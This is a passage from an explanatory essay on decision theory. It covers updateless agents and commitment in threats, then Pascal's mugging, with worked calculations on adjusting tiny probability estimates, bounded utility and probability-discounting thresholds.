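Another of Demski's examples needs no strange world. A coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100, and you pay. The next week he asks for another $100 over the same toss, and he says he will come every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, he would have brought you $10,000 each week that he predicted you would pay.

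By the hundredth week, you have given him $10,000 because of something that didn't happen. An updateless agent keeps paying, since the deal is as good each week as it was the first time. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish at some point, and suggests that anyone who doesn't should imagine that Omega uses a binary digit of π instead of a coin. You could then calculate the digit yourself and see that it couldn't have been different.

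Some readers said they would go on paying. Over fifty years, you would lose $260,000 if the coin landed tails or gain $26 million if it landed heads, which is a good bet if you can afford it. Repeating the payment adds nothing to the argument beyond the single case with larger sums. It mostly tests whether you stay confident in the prior once acting on it costs you money every week.

### Committing before you know enough

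*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, February 2024) argues that you can't get all the benefits of both learning and fixing your policy in advance. If your choice depends on what you learn, you can respond well to new facts, but other people can take advantage of knowing how you will respond. If you fix your choice in advance, nobody can manipulate you that way, but you are stuck with what you believed when you committed.

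The game of Chicken shows how fixing a response in advance can go wrong. If you wait to see what the other driver does, he can force you to swerve by driving on. That is a reason to commit to driving on before you learn anything about him, but if he reasons the same way, you both commit and crash. Each of you may have chosen well given your own prior, but the priors were wrong about the other driver.

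The same can happen with threats. In the shop example, refusing worked because the calculating threateners responded to your policy. A threatener who wants to avoid being deterred can make himself indiscriminate by committing to threaten everybody, whatever he predicts they will do. If you have also committed to refusing, he burns down your shop. Which of you gives way depends on who committed first, or on who the other believes committed first.

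One reply to Soto is that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information. It can plan to use a fact wherever doing so is best according to its prior, and to ignore the fact where using it would let others exploit the agent. Soto agrees, but says the problem remains because the agent has to decide in advance which facts to respond to, using its original beliefs. Agents with different priors will decide differently and may fail to coordinate. Soto was writing about whether superintelligent AI systems would avoid conflict by being updateless, and thinks it unlikely that most of them would settle on the same degree of updatelessness.

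### Revising the prior when you think of something new

*Open-minded updatelessness* suggests a compromise for agents who haven't thought of everything. When you become aware of a possibility you had never considered, you set a new prior that includes it and follow the policy you should have chosen at the start, given what you now realise was possible. You still don't update on ordinary evidence.

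Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors, so she plans to drive straight on whatever happens. The predictor doesn't swerve, and it occurs to her that he may be crazy. If she ignored this possibility, she would crash because she hadn't thought of it earlier. An open-minded Alice would ask what prior probability she should have given to crazy predictors, and swerve if it was high enough.

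But a normal predictor who foresees this can drive on in order to put the idea into her head. The post shows that an open-minded agent can't always both follow the best policy on its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. The post's preferred version accepts that risk.

This is a serious weakness for Pascal, because he had probably never considered the mugger's story before hearing it, and the mugger relies on presenting people with new stories. An open-minded Pascal adds the story to his prior as soon as he hears it, and the probability he gives it determines whether he pays. Under reverse Bayesianism, one proposal for such cases, the old possibilities should keep their probabilities relative to one another, but there is no rule for how much probability to give the new one. Some philosophers also reject the proposal because discovering a possibility can itself be evidence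 about the old ones.

Open-mindedness doesn't solve the Lizard World problem either. An agent who has never imagined Lizard World is unaffected by it, but once somebody describes it, the agent has to include it in the revised prior, and finding no lizards won't take it out again.

### Updating late

Demski considers another compromise, which he calls Eventual Learning. Let P₀ be your original prior and Pₜ the probabilities you would have at time t if you conditionalised on everything you had seen by then. An ordinary agent acts on Pₜ, and an updateless one always chooses its policy using P₀. Under Eventual Learning, you choose your policy at time t using the probabilities from an earlier time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. Any fact you learn will therefore eventually affect the probabilities you use to choose your policy.

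For example, if f(t) is half of t, then in week 40 you use the probabilities you had in week 20. If Omega tells you about his coin in week 10, you pay him every week until week 20 and then stop. If he tosses a new coin each week, you always pay, because you haven't yet updated on the latest toss. Lizard World also stops influencing you once your evidence that you live on Earth is old enough.

This gets both examples about right, but a patient threatener can exploit it. Suppose a calculating threatener first approaches you in week 10 and keeps repeating his threat. You refuse for ten weeks because your policy is meant to deter him. In week 20, you begin to treat his arrival as a settled fact, and paying looks better. If he can predict this and doesn't mind waiting, your refusal never deterred him. A longer delay makes you harder to exploit, but it also means that possibilities you have ruled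 out affect your decisions for longer.

In the essay, an imaginary critic objects that an updateless agent sacrifices something in the actual world only when its prior gives it a good reason to, and that Eventual Learning requires it to disregard that reason. Demski answers that a reason based on your prior is good only if the prior is good. He uses Eventual Learning to show that people who praise UDT for solving a problem have usually assumed that the agent already knows which problem it faces. He doesn't claim that Eventual Learning is a requirement of rationality.

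He also sketches a way to limit how much you must give up in one possible world for the sake of another, by imagining that the two worlds bargain. In his example, Omega will come five times and you start with $500. You maximise the product of what you would have in the two worlds, rather than your expected money.

| Times you pay | Money if heads | Money if tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
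| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Under bargaining, the best policy is to pay twice, whereas maximising expected money would mean paying all five times. Bargaining never lets the tails world lose everything, however much the heads world gains. This result is attractive, but it doesn't require bargaining. Maximising the product of two amounts is the same as maximising the average of their logarithms, so an ordinary updateless agent that valued money logarithmically, caring less about each extra dollar as it got richer, would also pay twice. Demski calls the bargaining idea hand-waving for now and lists a proper version as an open problem.

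### Which prior should you fix?

The reader who raised the apple-hating god doubted that any of this was about learning. He was happy to keep paying Omega every week, and he didn't think a prior was simply a matter of personal opinion. He saw working out what priors are, and what should be in them, as an unfinished part of philosophy. If we find that we should never have given Lizard World the probability we did, we can correct the prior without updating on any observation.

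Demski thinks this is close to his own position. He imagines that we are about to build an updateless AI and have to give it a prior. We want it to use ours, which we can't write down but have narrowed to two candidates. If one of them would lead to disaster, we would want the AI to find out which is correct and then act on that one alone. Demski argues that we don't yet know which prior we endorse either, so we shouldn't commit to our current best guess.

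Perhaps an updateless agent could plan in advance to act on the result of a later calculation. Suppose one envelope holds $100, opening the other will cost you $10,000, and you can find out which is which by doing a long calculation. You can plan to do the calculation and open the envelope it identifies without changing your prior.

Fixing the response in advance works when each hypothesis concerns only its own world, but not always when a hypothesis also makes claims about other worlds. For example, an agent might give even odds to two views about what is worth making. On the first view, puppies are worth 90 and rainbows nothing, while on the second, rainbows are worth 100 and puppies nothing. The agent will find out which view is true in its world before it makes anything.

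| Plan | Each view counts only its own world | Each view counts both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever turns out to be valuable | 95 | 95 |

In the second column, the best plan is to learn nothing and make rainbows. The agent makes rainbows even after finding out that only puppies matter, because on the other view rainbows would have been valuable in this world too. Similarly, an agent who is unsure which prior is correct may plan to act the same way whichever it turns out to be.

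So reflection has to be able to change the prior from outside the plan, and this loses some of the intended benefit of fixing it. Another of Demski's critics asks why updating on which beliefs we endorse should be safe, since somebody might punish us for that too. A threatener who knows that you may reconsider your prior has a reason to threaten you and then offer you arguments. And Pascal, facing a mugger, can't easily tell whether he has discovered that his prior was mistaken or is only looking for one that lets him keep his wallet.

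## Should a plan correct for mistakes in judging tiny probabilities?

A plan should correct for the mistakes you expect to make. But the correction can raise a tiny probability as well as lower it, and it rarely protects you from a mugger who can increase his offer.

Pascal's plan at home matched his choice in the alley partly because we assumed he would update without error. Suppose instead that he sometimes misjudges how likely a mugger is to be honest. The probability he assigns in the alley is then only a rough estimate of the one his evidence supports, and the best plan may be not to act on it.

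### Combining a rough estimate with a prior

The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate adds ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore gets about 3.97, while a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 gets 4.70. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky argues that we should adjust estimates of how much good an action will do in the same way, by combining each one with a prior over how good such actions usually are.

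If the prior and the estimate's error both follow bell curves, you weight each figure by one divided by its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

adjusted estimate = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) / (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

With Karnofsky's prior, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the formula reduces to the estimate divided by (1 + error variance). Suppose you estimate one charity's value at 2, with a standard error of 1, and another's at 10, with a standard error of 10. The formula adjusts the first estimate to 2/2 = 1 and the second to 10/101, or about 0.1, because the second is much less precise.

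He applies this to Pascal's mugging by supposing that a claim to be worth X is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X. The error then has a standard deviation of X, and the adjusted value is

X / (X² + 1)

Under Karnofsky's formula, the value of paying is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10, and about 0.001 when X is 1,000. Past X = 1, a bigger threat gives you less reason to pay. Suppose instead that someone assigns a 99.99% chance to the mugger's claim being worthless and otherwise takes it at face value. If X is a million, that person values paying at 100, while Karnofsky's formula gives about a millionth.

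You can take a large claim more seriously when independent estimates support it. In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky supposes that several independent estimates all come to X, each with an error of X. With one estimate, the adjusted value can never exceed 0.5. With 100 estimates, it can reach 5, when X is 10. A mugger who repeats the same claim 100 times provides only one estimate, because the repetitions aren't independent.

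Adjusting estimates also corrects for the bias created by choosing the option with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that this option will, on average, turn out worse than estimated, because errors in its favor helped it rank first. If ten charities are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 too high on average. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustments, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* describes how its researchers similarly lower inputs, such as the measured effects of vitamin A supplements, to values they find more plausible.

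### Why does a bigger claim count for less?

Karnofsky's result for the mugging depends on how fast the error grows with the estimate, X. Toby Ord, commenting on the follow-up post, doubted that the error should grow as fast as X and suggested X/2 or √X. With an error of X/2, the adjusted value still rises to a peak, of 1 at X = 2, and then falls. With an error of √X, it becomes X/(X + 1), which keeps rising towards 1. If the error grew more slowly than √X, the adjusted value would grow without limit, and the mugger could win by naming a bigger number.

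Karnofsky replied that for back-of-the-envelope estimates, the chance that the true value is zero or less should stay the same however large the estimate is. That requires the error to grow in proportion to the estimate, X, which makes the claim hardly any evidence. If the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of X, an estimate of X is only about 1.65 times as probable if the action is worth X as it is if the action is worth nothing. This may be reasonable when a stranger offers only his word, but not when he has just made the sky open.

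The thin tail of the prior matters too. Carl Shulman, another commenter, pointed out that a bell-curve prior for charities would make you deny how much good smallpox vaccination did, even in hindsight. He also used asteroid tracking to show that such a prior leads to absurd conclusions about the future. For a few million dollars a year, astronomers have found most of the asteroids big enough to cause a mass extinction. If humanity has a long and populous future, that money was spent extraordinarily well. But the prior makes such effective spending almost impossible, so you could conclude that humanity has no such future without studying the question.

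Karnofsky agreed that a bell curve is unrealistic for lives saved, but defended a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. He thought the analysis would carry over, but it does so only if the error, counted in orders of magnitude, also grows with the claim. Suppose the prior is centred on an action worth 1 and has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, meaning a factor of ten, and someone claims that an action is worth 10¹⁸. If the error is also one order of magnitude, the middle of your adjusted range is 10⁹, and a larger claim would raise it further. If the error is eighteen orders of magnitude, the middle is only about 1.1.

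Logarithms also make it easy to confuse the middle of a range with its average. Ord noted that if you measured impact by the logarithm of lives saved, saving 100 people would be exactly as good as an even chance of saving 10 or 1,000, even though the gamble saves 505 on average. Karnofsky said he meant to use logarithms only for making the adjustment, so you would still have to convert the result back into an average number of lives. Guy Srinivasan, a commenter on GiveWell's original post, found a similar mistake in the accompanying mathematics, which gave a log-normal error a mean of 1 when 1 was its median. He recalculated and found that rough estimates still ended up with small adjusted values. The difference between median and mean matters much more for Pascal.

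### Guesses that carry no information

Russell's dialogue applies correcting for error to the probability that the mugger is honest. After Pascal shows that planning ahead by itself changes nothing, Arnauld asks how sure Pascal is that he will judge this probability correctly in a dark alley.

They begin with a simple model. Given how he looks, a mugger has either a High probability of being honest, 10⁻¹⁶, or a Low one, 10⁻²⁰. Pascal is equally likely to meet either kind, and he can't tell them apart at all. Whichever he meets, he is equally likely to guess High or Low. So whatever he guesses, the average probability that the man is honest is

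½ × 10⁻¹⁶ + ½ × 10⁻²⁰ = 5.0005 × 10⁻¹⁷

Suppose the mugger asks Pascal to guess the probability that the mugger will keep his promise, then offers enough happy days to make the deal look worth 1.5 wallets based on that guess.

| Pascal's guess | Days offered | Value of the offer, judged at home | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (10⁻¹⁶) | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.75 days | Refuse |
| Low (10⁻²⁰) | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 7,500 days | Accept |

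The wallet is worth one day, so Pascal should, surprisingly, refuse the muggers he thinks more trustworthy and pay the ones he thinks less trustworthy. The mugger bases his offer on Pascal's guess, which is unrelated to the mugger's honesty. When Pascal guesses Low, the offer is ten thousand times as large, and the mugger is just as likely to be honest.

When Pascal guesses High, his guess is 1.9998 times the average probability, so he should roughly halve the value he puts on the offer. (The draft of the dialogue gives the average as 5.005 × 10⁻¹⁷ and the discount as 1.9995, which makes no difference to the plan.) After halving, he would turn down an offer with a 50% return. But he would still accept the mugger's offer in Bostrom's story, because he valued it at 100 wallets and half of that is still about 50.

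### Should Pascal treat his own estimate as evidence?

Pascal objects that behaving as the model describes would be a strange mistake. If he knows that his guesses carry no information, he should keep his probability at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ rather than change it to 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻²⁰.

Pascal generalises this into a rule. If he estimates the probability that the mugger is honest at p, he should instead adopt q, the probability he gave before the meeting to the mugger being honest, given that he would estimate p. His plan and his choice then agree again. To offer a 50% return at a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, a mugger has to promise about 3 × 10¹⁶ days, and Pascal accepts that offer both when planning at home and when choosing in the alley.

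Arnauld answers that the rule gives up conditionalisation as they had understood it. Pascal has seen the mugger's face, which changes the probability that the mugger is honest, even if Pascal can't work out by how much. If Pascal can misjudge what the face implies, he can also misjudge what his own estimate implies, so a new rule for updating doesn't guarantee that he will follow it correctly.

Pascal says he could hardly go wrong in the simple model, where he only has to keep his prior. Arnauld agrees, but says this shows the model is too simple. Pascal has some ability to judge people, so he should change his probability somewhat, and he may get the amount wrong.

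Philosophers discuss this problem under the heading of higher-order evidence, roughly evidence about how well you are responding to your evidence. A common example is a pilot who works out that she has enough fuel and then learns that a lack of oxygen may be impairing her reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* notes that authors understand the term differently, so any definition is likely to be controversial.

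Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, shows that the usual accuracy argument supports "steadfastness", the view that the news about oxygen shouldn't change what the pilot believes about the fuel. This would count against Pascal's rule. But the argument compares ways of updating by how accurate you would be if you carried them out perfectly, which can be misleading. Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, give the example of a plan to be certain of every truth. It would make you perfectly accurate if you could carry it out, but if you tried, you would probably end up certain of some falsehoods.

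Schwarz, in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, explains that the standard account assumes you always update on evidence when it is true and never when it is false. Pascal doesn't meet this assumption in a dark alley. He can agree that conditionalising correctly on the mugger's appearance would be best, and still plan to do something else because he expects to conditionalise badly.

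We may not be able to treat higher-order evidence as a special case, either. In *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, Hedden and Dorst (2021) argue that under standard assumptions, nearly every piece of evidence bears partly on what it is rational to think. If so, the mugger's pale face is evidence both about the mugger and about what it is rational for Pascal to think of him.

### Errors in orders of magnitude

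In Russell's second model, Pascal's estimates carry some information. Arnauld measures probabilities by the base-10 logarithm of the odds, which for very small probabilities is almost the same as the logarithm of the probability, so 10⁻¹⁶ becomes about −16.

Before Pascal meets the mugger, his prior for the base-10 logarithm of the correct probability is a bell curve with a mean of −16 and a standard deviation of 2, so he is about 95% confident that the probability lies between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹². His estimate of the logarithm also follows a bell curve, centred on the correct value with a standard deviation of 3, so he is as likely to estimate the probability ten times too high as ten times too low.

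Suppose he estimates 10⁻¹². Karnofsky's formula for combining a prior with an estimate gives the mean of the adjusted bell curve, m, and its variance is v:

m = (−16/4 − 12/9) / (1/4 + 1/9) = −14.77

v = 1 / (1/4 + 1/9) = 2.77

In the draft, Arnauld concludes that Pascal should cut his estimate by a factor of 225. Pascal would then refuse an offer that seemed worth 100 wallets but accept one that seemed worth 1,000.

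This figure looks wrong. The middle of Pascal's adjusted range is indeed far below his estimate, at 10⁻¹⁴·⁷⁷. But expected utility depends on the average probability, and the average is higher than the middle. The average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴, for instance, is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. For a bell curve in base-10 logarithms, the average is

10^(m + v × ln(10)/2) = 10^(−14.77 + 3.19) = 10^(−11.58) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻¹²

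So Pascal should raise his estimate by a factor of about 2.6. The draft's figure appears to come from using 1/4 + 1/9 = 0.36 as the variance instead of its reciprocal, 2.77. A variance of 0.36 would give an average of 10^(−14.35), about 225 times smaller than 10⁻¹². Using 0.36 also reproduces the draft's other two figures. The last column below shows the results if Pascal's prior has a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2.

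| Pascal's estimate | Draft's correction | Recalculated | Recalculated with a narrower prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | Divide by 5,000 | Divide by 9 | Divide by 23,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | Divide by 225 | Multiply by 2.6 | Divide by 370 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | Multiply by 1,500 | Multiply by 900,000 | Multiply by 43,000 |

With the original prior, Pascal should lower his estimate only when it is above about 4 × 10⁻¹², which will happen with about one mugger in ten. He should turn down an offer that looks worth 100 wallets only when his estimate is above about 3 × 10⁻⁹, which will happen with about one mugger in fifty.

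This weakens Arnauld's conclusion that we have a principled reason to expect overestimates of tiny probabilities. He argues that an error of some orders of magnitude upwards adds more than an equal error downwards takes away. That is true if you fix the correct probability and average over Pascal's possible estimates. But in the alley, Pascal knows his estimate and doesn't know the correct probability. The chance that it is much higher than his estimate raises the average by more than the chance that it is much lower reduces it. He should scale down only if the prior, which pulls the estimate towards 10⁻¹⁶, has a stronger effect than this. With the narrower prior, it usually does, and he should again discount an estimate of 10⁻¹².

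The answer also depends heavily on the upper end of Pascal's prior. When he estimates 10⁻¹², half of the average comes from the possibility that the correct probability is above 4 × 10⁻⁹, even though after making the estimate he gives that possibility only about one chance in 16,000. If he had been certain from the start that the correct probability was never above 10⁻¹², he would have ruled out only about the top 2% of his prior, but he would now have to divide his estimate by about 24 instead of multiplying it by 2.6. It is hard to see how he could know the upper end of his prior that well.

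The recalculation makes the other conclusion stranger. Pascal and Arnauld accept that a surprisingly low estimate is probably too low, so Pascal should plan to scale it up. In the draft, he would pay a suspicious-looking mugger whose offer seems worth only a thousandth of a happy day. On the corrected figures, if he estimates a probability of 10⁻²⁰, he would pay even if the offer seemed worth only a little over a millionth of a day.

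### Why the mugger can still win

Even where the correction is a discount, Arnauld admits that it will always be finite. If Pascal plans to divide his estimates by 225, the mugger has to make an offer that looks more than 225 times as valuable as the wallet. Dividing by a billion would require a larger offer, but some offer will always be large enough.

Karnofsky's formula avoids this because it divides the claim by X² + 1, so the discount grows faster than the claim. In Russell's models, the errors are about the mugger's honesty and don't depend on the size of his offer. To be safe from every offer, Pascal would have to expect his errors to get worse as the offers got bigger, or have a prior that made bigger offers sufficiently less likely to be honored.

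Arnauld separates this theoretical problem from a practical one. He imagines twenty-first-century people choosing between nets that protect children from fever and a speculative project that would help far more people if it worked. Nobody is raising the stakes in response to their estimates, so a finite discount can change what they ought to do. Suppose their prior and errors are like Pascal's in the second model, and they estimate the project's chance of success at 10⁻¹⁰, which makes it look 100 times as good as the nets. Dividing that estimate by 5,000, as in the draft, would favour the nets, but dividing it by 9 leaves the project about eleven times as good.

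## Do bounded utilities or ignoring small probabilities make the prior matter less?

A finite discount doesn't protect Pascal from a mugger who can always make a bigger offer. Two other proposals, limiting how much any outcome can matter and ignoring probabilities below some threshold, are meant to protect him. The limit makes Pascal's prior matter more, because the mugger can no longer make up for a low prior by naming a bigger number. With the threshold, Pascal's response can depend on whether he applies it to his prior or to his posterior.

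### A limit on the stakes

Suppose the worst thing the mugger could do is at most M times as bad as paying him. If his threat has posterior probability p, the expected benefit of paying is at most p × M times the cost, so you should refuse whenever p is below 1/M.

Suppose M is 10¹² and your prior for a genuine threat is 10⁻³⁰. The mugger has to raise the probability to 10⁻¹², so his evidence must multiply the odds by 10¹⁸, which takes about 60 bits. Threatening more people doesn't reduce the evidence he needs, because a threat to 3↑↑↑3 lives also counts for at most M.

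| Prior | Likelihood ratio needed | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | None | 0 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10⁻²¹ | A billion | 30 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 10¹⁸ | 60 |

If utility is bounded, a mugger needs a finite amount of evidence to persuade you, and your prior determines how much. If utility were unbounded and your prior didn't fall as the stakes grew, he could offset a drop in your prior from 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻³⁰ by adding nine zeros to his threat. With bounded utility, he needs another 30 bits of evidence, which he may not be able to provide. If the chance of a hallucination limits the strength of his evidence to a billion to one, as in the earlier example, anyone with a prior below 10⁻²¹ should refuse no matter what he does.

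Expected utilities are finite here, so the plan you make at home matches the choice you would make in the alley, if the other assumptions hold. With a prior of 10⁻³⁰, you plan to pay only if the evidence is at least 10¹⁸ to one. The chance of ever seeing such evidence is at most 10⁻³⁰ ÷ 10⁻¹², or 10⁻¹⁸.

All this depends on M being small enough. Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that someone whose utility function has a very high limit will still pay the mugger. If M were 10⁴⁰, you would pay with a prior of 10⁻³⁰ and no evidence.

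A limit on utility doesn't guarantee a small M, because M also depends on how much the cost of paying matters. Suppose the utility of a world with n people is n ÷ (n + 10¹²), which never reaches 1, and five dollars would save a thousandth of a life elsewhere. If ten billion people exist, losing all of them is about 10¹³ times as bad as losing the five dollars. If 10²⁰ people exist, it is about 10³¹ times as bad, because utility is then so close to its limit that a thousandth of a life adds almost nothing. Someone who believed in the larger population would pay a mugger who threatened everyone, even if their prior for the threat was 10⁻³⁰ and they had no evidence for it.

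### Do moral stakes have a limit?

The main objection to bounded utility is that moral stakes don't seem to have a limit. You might accept that an extra year matters less to someone who has already lived a billion years. But resisting threats requires a limit on how bad things can get, and Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, find this especially hard to believe. An extra year of a bad life doesn't seem less bad because many bad years came before it.

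Kosonen gives an example of a choice between two options that depend on a fair coin. With the first, heads brings a large number of unhappy lives into existence and tails gives one person a lollipop. With the second, heads brings far more unhappy lives into existence and tails gives two people lollipops. If utility is bounded and both heads outcomes are close enough to the lower bound, the second option is better, because the chance of one extra lollipop outweighs an equal chance of a vast amount of extra misery.

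A limit on utility can also make you favor acts that help only in unlikely cases. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians have good evidence that the past was happy too, but can't rule out the theory that earlier generations faked the records. If the past was happy, the world is already near the limit, so helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. If it was miserable, helping a few people adds much more. So an act that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true may be better than one that helps everyone only if it is false. The decision then depends on the prior for how happy the distant past was, which nobody can change.

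You could say that value has no limit but that the utility you use for decisions does. This makes you extremely cautious about risk when the outcomes are good, and extremely willing to gamble when they are bad, because making a terrible outcome far worse barely lowers its utility. Kosonen also shows that if you measure how good an outcome is by total well-being but decide with a bounded function of that total, you will sometimes choose a gamble that is worse for some people and better for nobody.

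Defenders of bounded utility reply that the standard axioms of expected utility require it. One of these axioms, Continuity, implies that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then a gamble between X and Z is worse than Y when the chance of X is small enough. For example, X could be a St Petersburg game with prizes in happy days, Y one happy day, and Z nothing. If utility is unbounded and each day counts equally, X has infinite expected utility, and so does any gamble with a chance of X, however small. Such a gamble is never worse than one happy day, which violates Continuity.

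This reply relies on a gamble with infinitely many possible outcomes, but the mugger's offer has only two. As noted earlier, the axioms allow unbounded utility if you don't have to rank gambles like the St Petersburg game, so someone could accept the axioms for ordinary gambles and still pay the mugger. The axioms also don't determine the limit, M. They allow both 10¹² and 10¹⁰⁰, and only the smaller limit protects you from a mugger with no evidence.

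### Which probability do you compare with the threshold?

Probability discounting leaves the stakes unlimited and treats small enough probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who devised the original St Petersburg game, suggested it in a letter of 1714, so some philosophers call it Nicolausian discounting. Bradley Monton defended it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). In the simplest version, you assume that no outcome with a probability below a chosen threshold will happen, scale up the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and then maximise expected utility.

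Kosonen reports several proposed thresholds. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, which he took to be a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, a risk that sensible people ignore. Condorcet chose one in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chances of dying within a day, which he thought would worry nobody. Monton's threshold is about one in two quadrillion, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands tails fifty times in a row, and he thinks other people may reasonably choose differently.

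Under Monton's threshold of one in two quadrillion, Bostrom's Pascal keeps his wallet, because he gives the mugger's promise a probability of only 10⁻¹⁶. But evidence favoring the promise by only ten to one would raise that probability to 10⁻¹⁵, which is above the threshold. The promised 10¹⁸ days would then have an expected value of 1,000 days, and he would pay.

You also have to decide when to apply the threshold. Suppose you ignore probabilities below 10⁻¹⁰, and the threatened loss is 10¹² times as bad as paying. At home, you think there is a 10⁻⁸ chance of seeing some evidence, e, and a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of both seeing e and facing a genuine threat. If you see e, the posterior probability of a genuine threat is 10⁻¹⁵ ÷ 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁷.

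| When you judge | Probability of a genuine threat | Expected gain from paying, with no threshold | Response with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home, before e | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.001 − 0.00000001 | Ignore the threat and refuse |
| After seeing e | 10⁻⁷ | 100,000 − 1 | Count the threat and pay |

Without a threshold, you would pay in both cases, as the earlier algebra shows. The threshold is 10⁻¹⁰ in both rows, but the probability of the threat differs by a factor of 100 million. At home, that probability is below the threshold, so you ignore it. The chance that you will have to pay is 10⁻⁸, which is above the threshold, so a plan to pay looks like a cost with no benefit.

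Suppose e is rarer, so that the chance of seeing it is 10⁻¹², while the chance of seeing e and facing a genuine threat is still 10⁻¹⁵. When planning at home, you would ignore both the loss of your money and the disaster, so paying and refusing would tie. If you break ties by ordinary expected utility, you would plan to pay. You would then pay after seeing very rare evidence but refuse after seeing evidence that is only fairly rare.

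The answer also depends on whether you plan for threats separately or together. You would ignore each of 200,000 threats like the one in the table if you planned for it separately, but the chance that at least one is genuine could be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is above the threshold. Kosonen describes a similar problem for groups. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and each of many defence systems has a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, the asteroid will almost certainly hit, even though it would probably have missed if they had all tried.

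### What each choice of threshold costs

Suppose you apply the threshold to your prior, plan to refuse, and then stick to the plan whatever you see. Philosophers call sticking to a plan like this resolute choice. Kosonen shows that combining it with discounting small probabilities can make you accept a nearly even chance of disaster.

For example, suppose there is a 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance of evidence that would make the threat 49% probable. When you plan at home, the chance of seeing that evidence and facing a genuine threat is 0.98 × 10⁻¹⁰, just below the threshold, so you ignore it. The chance of seeing the evidence and paying for nothing is 1.02 × 10⁻¹⁰, just above the threshold, so you count it and plan to refuse. If the evidence turns up, you keep your five dollars and accept a 49% chance of the disaster, however terrible it is. The prior determines your response even though the evidence has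 made the threat almost as likely as not.

Letting the threshold change what you believe would be worse still, because once you give the threat zero probability, no evidence can raise it. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) lists other problems with giving a possibility zero probability. You become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between risking a bad outcome and risking a much worse one. You also refuse every bet on the possibility, whatever the odds. To keep the threshold from changing your beliefs, you need two sets of probabilities, one for updating and another for choosing.

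If you apply the threshold to your posterior instead, you will respond to the evidence, but you may pay to stop yourself from doing so. Suppose there is an even chance that tomorrow you will face a threat with a 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ probability of being genuine. If you face it, that probability will be above the threshold, so you would hand over your wallet. Today, the probability that you will face the threat and that it is genuine is 0.75 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is below the threshold, so you ignore it and consider only the even chance of losing your wallet. You would therefore give up almost half the wallet's value today if someone could make it impossible for you to pay tomorrow, even though you could refuse tomorrow for free.

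This is a version of what Kosonen calls the Independence Money Pump. Independence is the axiom that if X is better than Y, then a chance of X is better than the same chance of Y, provided you get the same thing otherwise. Your preferences violate it because tomorrow you will prefer handing over the wallet to running the risk, but today you prefer an even chance of running the risk to an even chance of handing over the wallet. Expected utility satisfies Independence, which is why the earlier algebra gave the same answer for planning and acting.

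You could avoid this trap by making each choice without considering what you will do later. But Kosonen gives an example, with the threshold just below 1%, in which this leads you to accept the kind of long shot that discounting is supposed to rule out.

1. You are offered a 1% chance of winning $10, and otherwise you lose one cent. You accept.
2. If you win, you can exchange the $10 for a 1% chance of $10,000, with a loss of $10 otherwise. You accept again.
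3. If you win again, you can exchange the $10,000 for a 1% chance of $10 million, with a loss of $10,000 otherwise. You accept this too.

In each of the three bets, the chance of winning is above the threshold. But at the start, your chance of ending up with $10 million is one in a million, and otherwise you will lose something. If someone had offered you all of them as a single gamble, you would have ignored the prize.

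We could also drop the threshold and say that Pascal *knows* the mugger is lying, so he can ignore any possibility that conflicts with what he knows. Kosonen shows that this leads to the same conflict, because Pascal can lose that knowledge when he gets new evidence. Suppose ticket A pays a great prize if all seven of your lottery numbers are right, and ticket B pays a modest prize if at least five are. You know that A won't win, but you don't know that B won't, so you prefer B. If you then learn that five of your numbers are right, you no longer know that A has lost, and you want to exchange B for A. You can foresee this, so you would pay beforehand to avoid being offered the exchange. Similarly, Pascal may know at home that every mugger is lying and no longer know it once he sees the sky open.

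### Can a better version of discounting help?

The simplest version of discounting has problems even when no evidence arrives. In a raffle with a trillion tickets and a slightly different prize for each, every prize has a probability below 10⁻¹⁰, so you would ignore them all. The simplest version also makes you indifferent between a free ticket with a tiny chance of a million dollars and no ticket.

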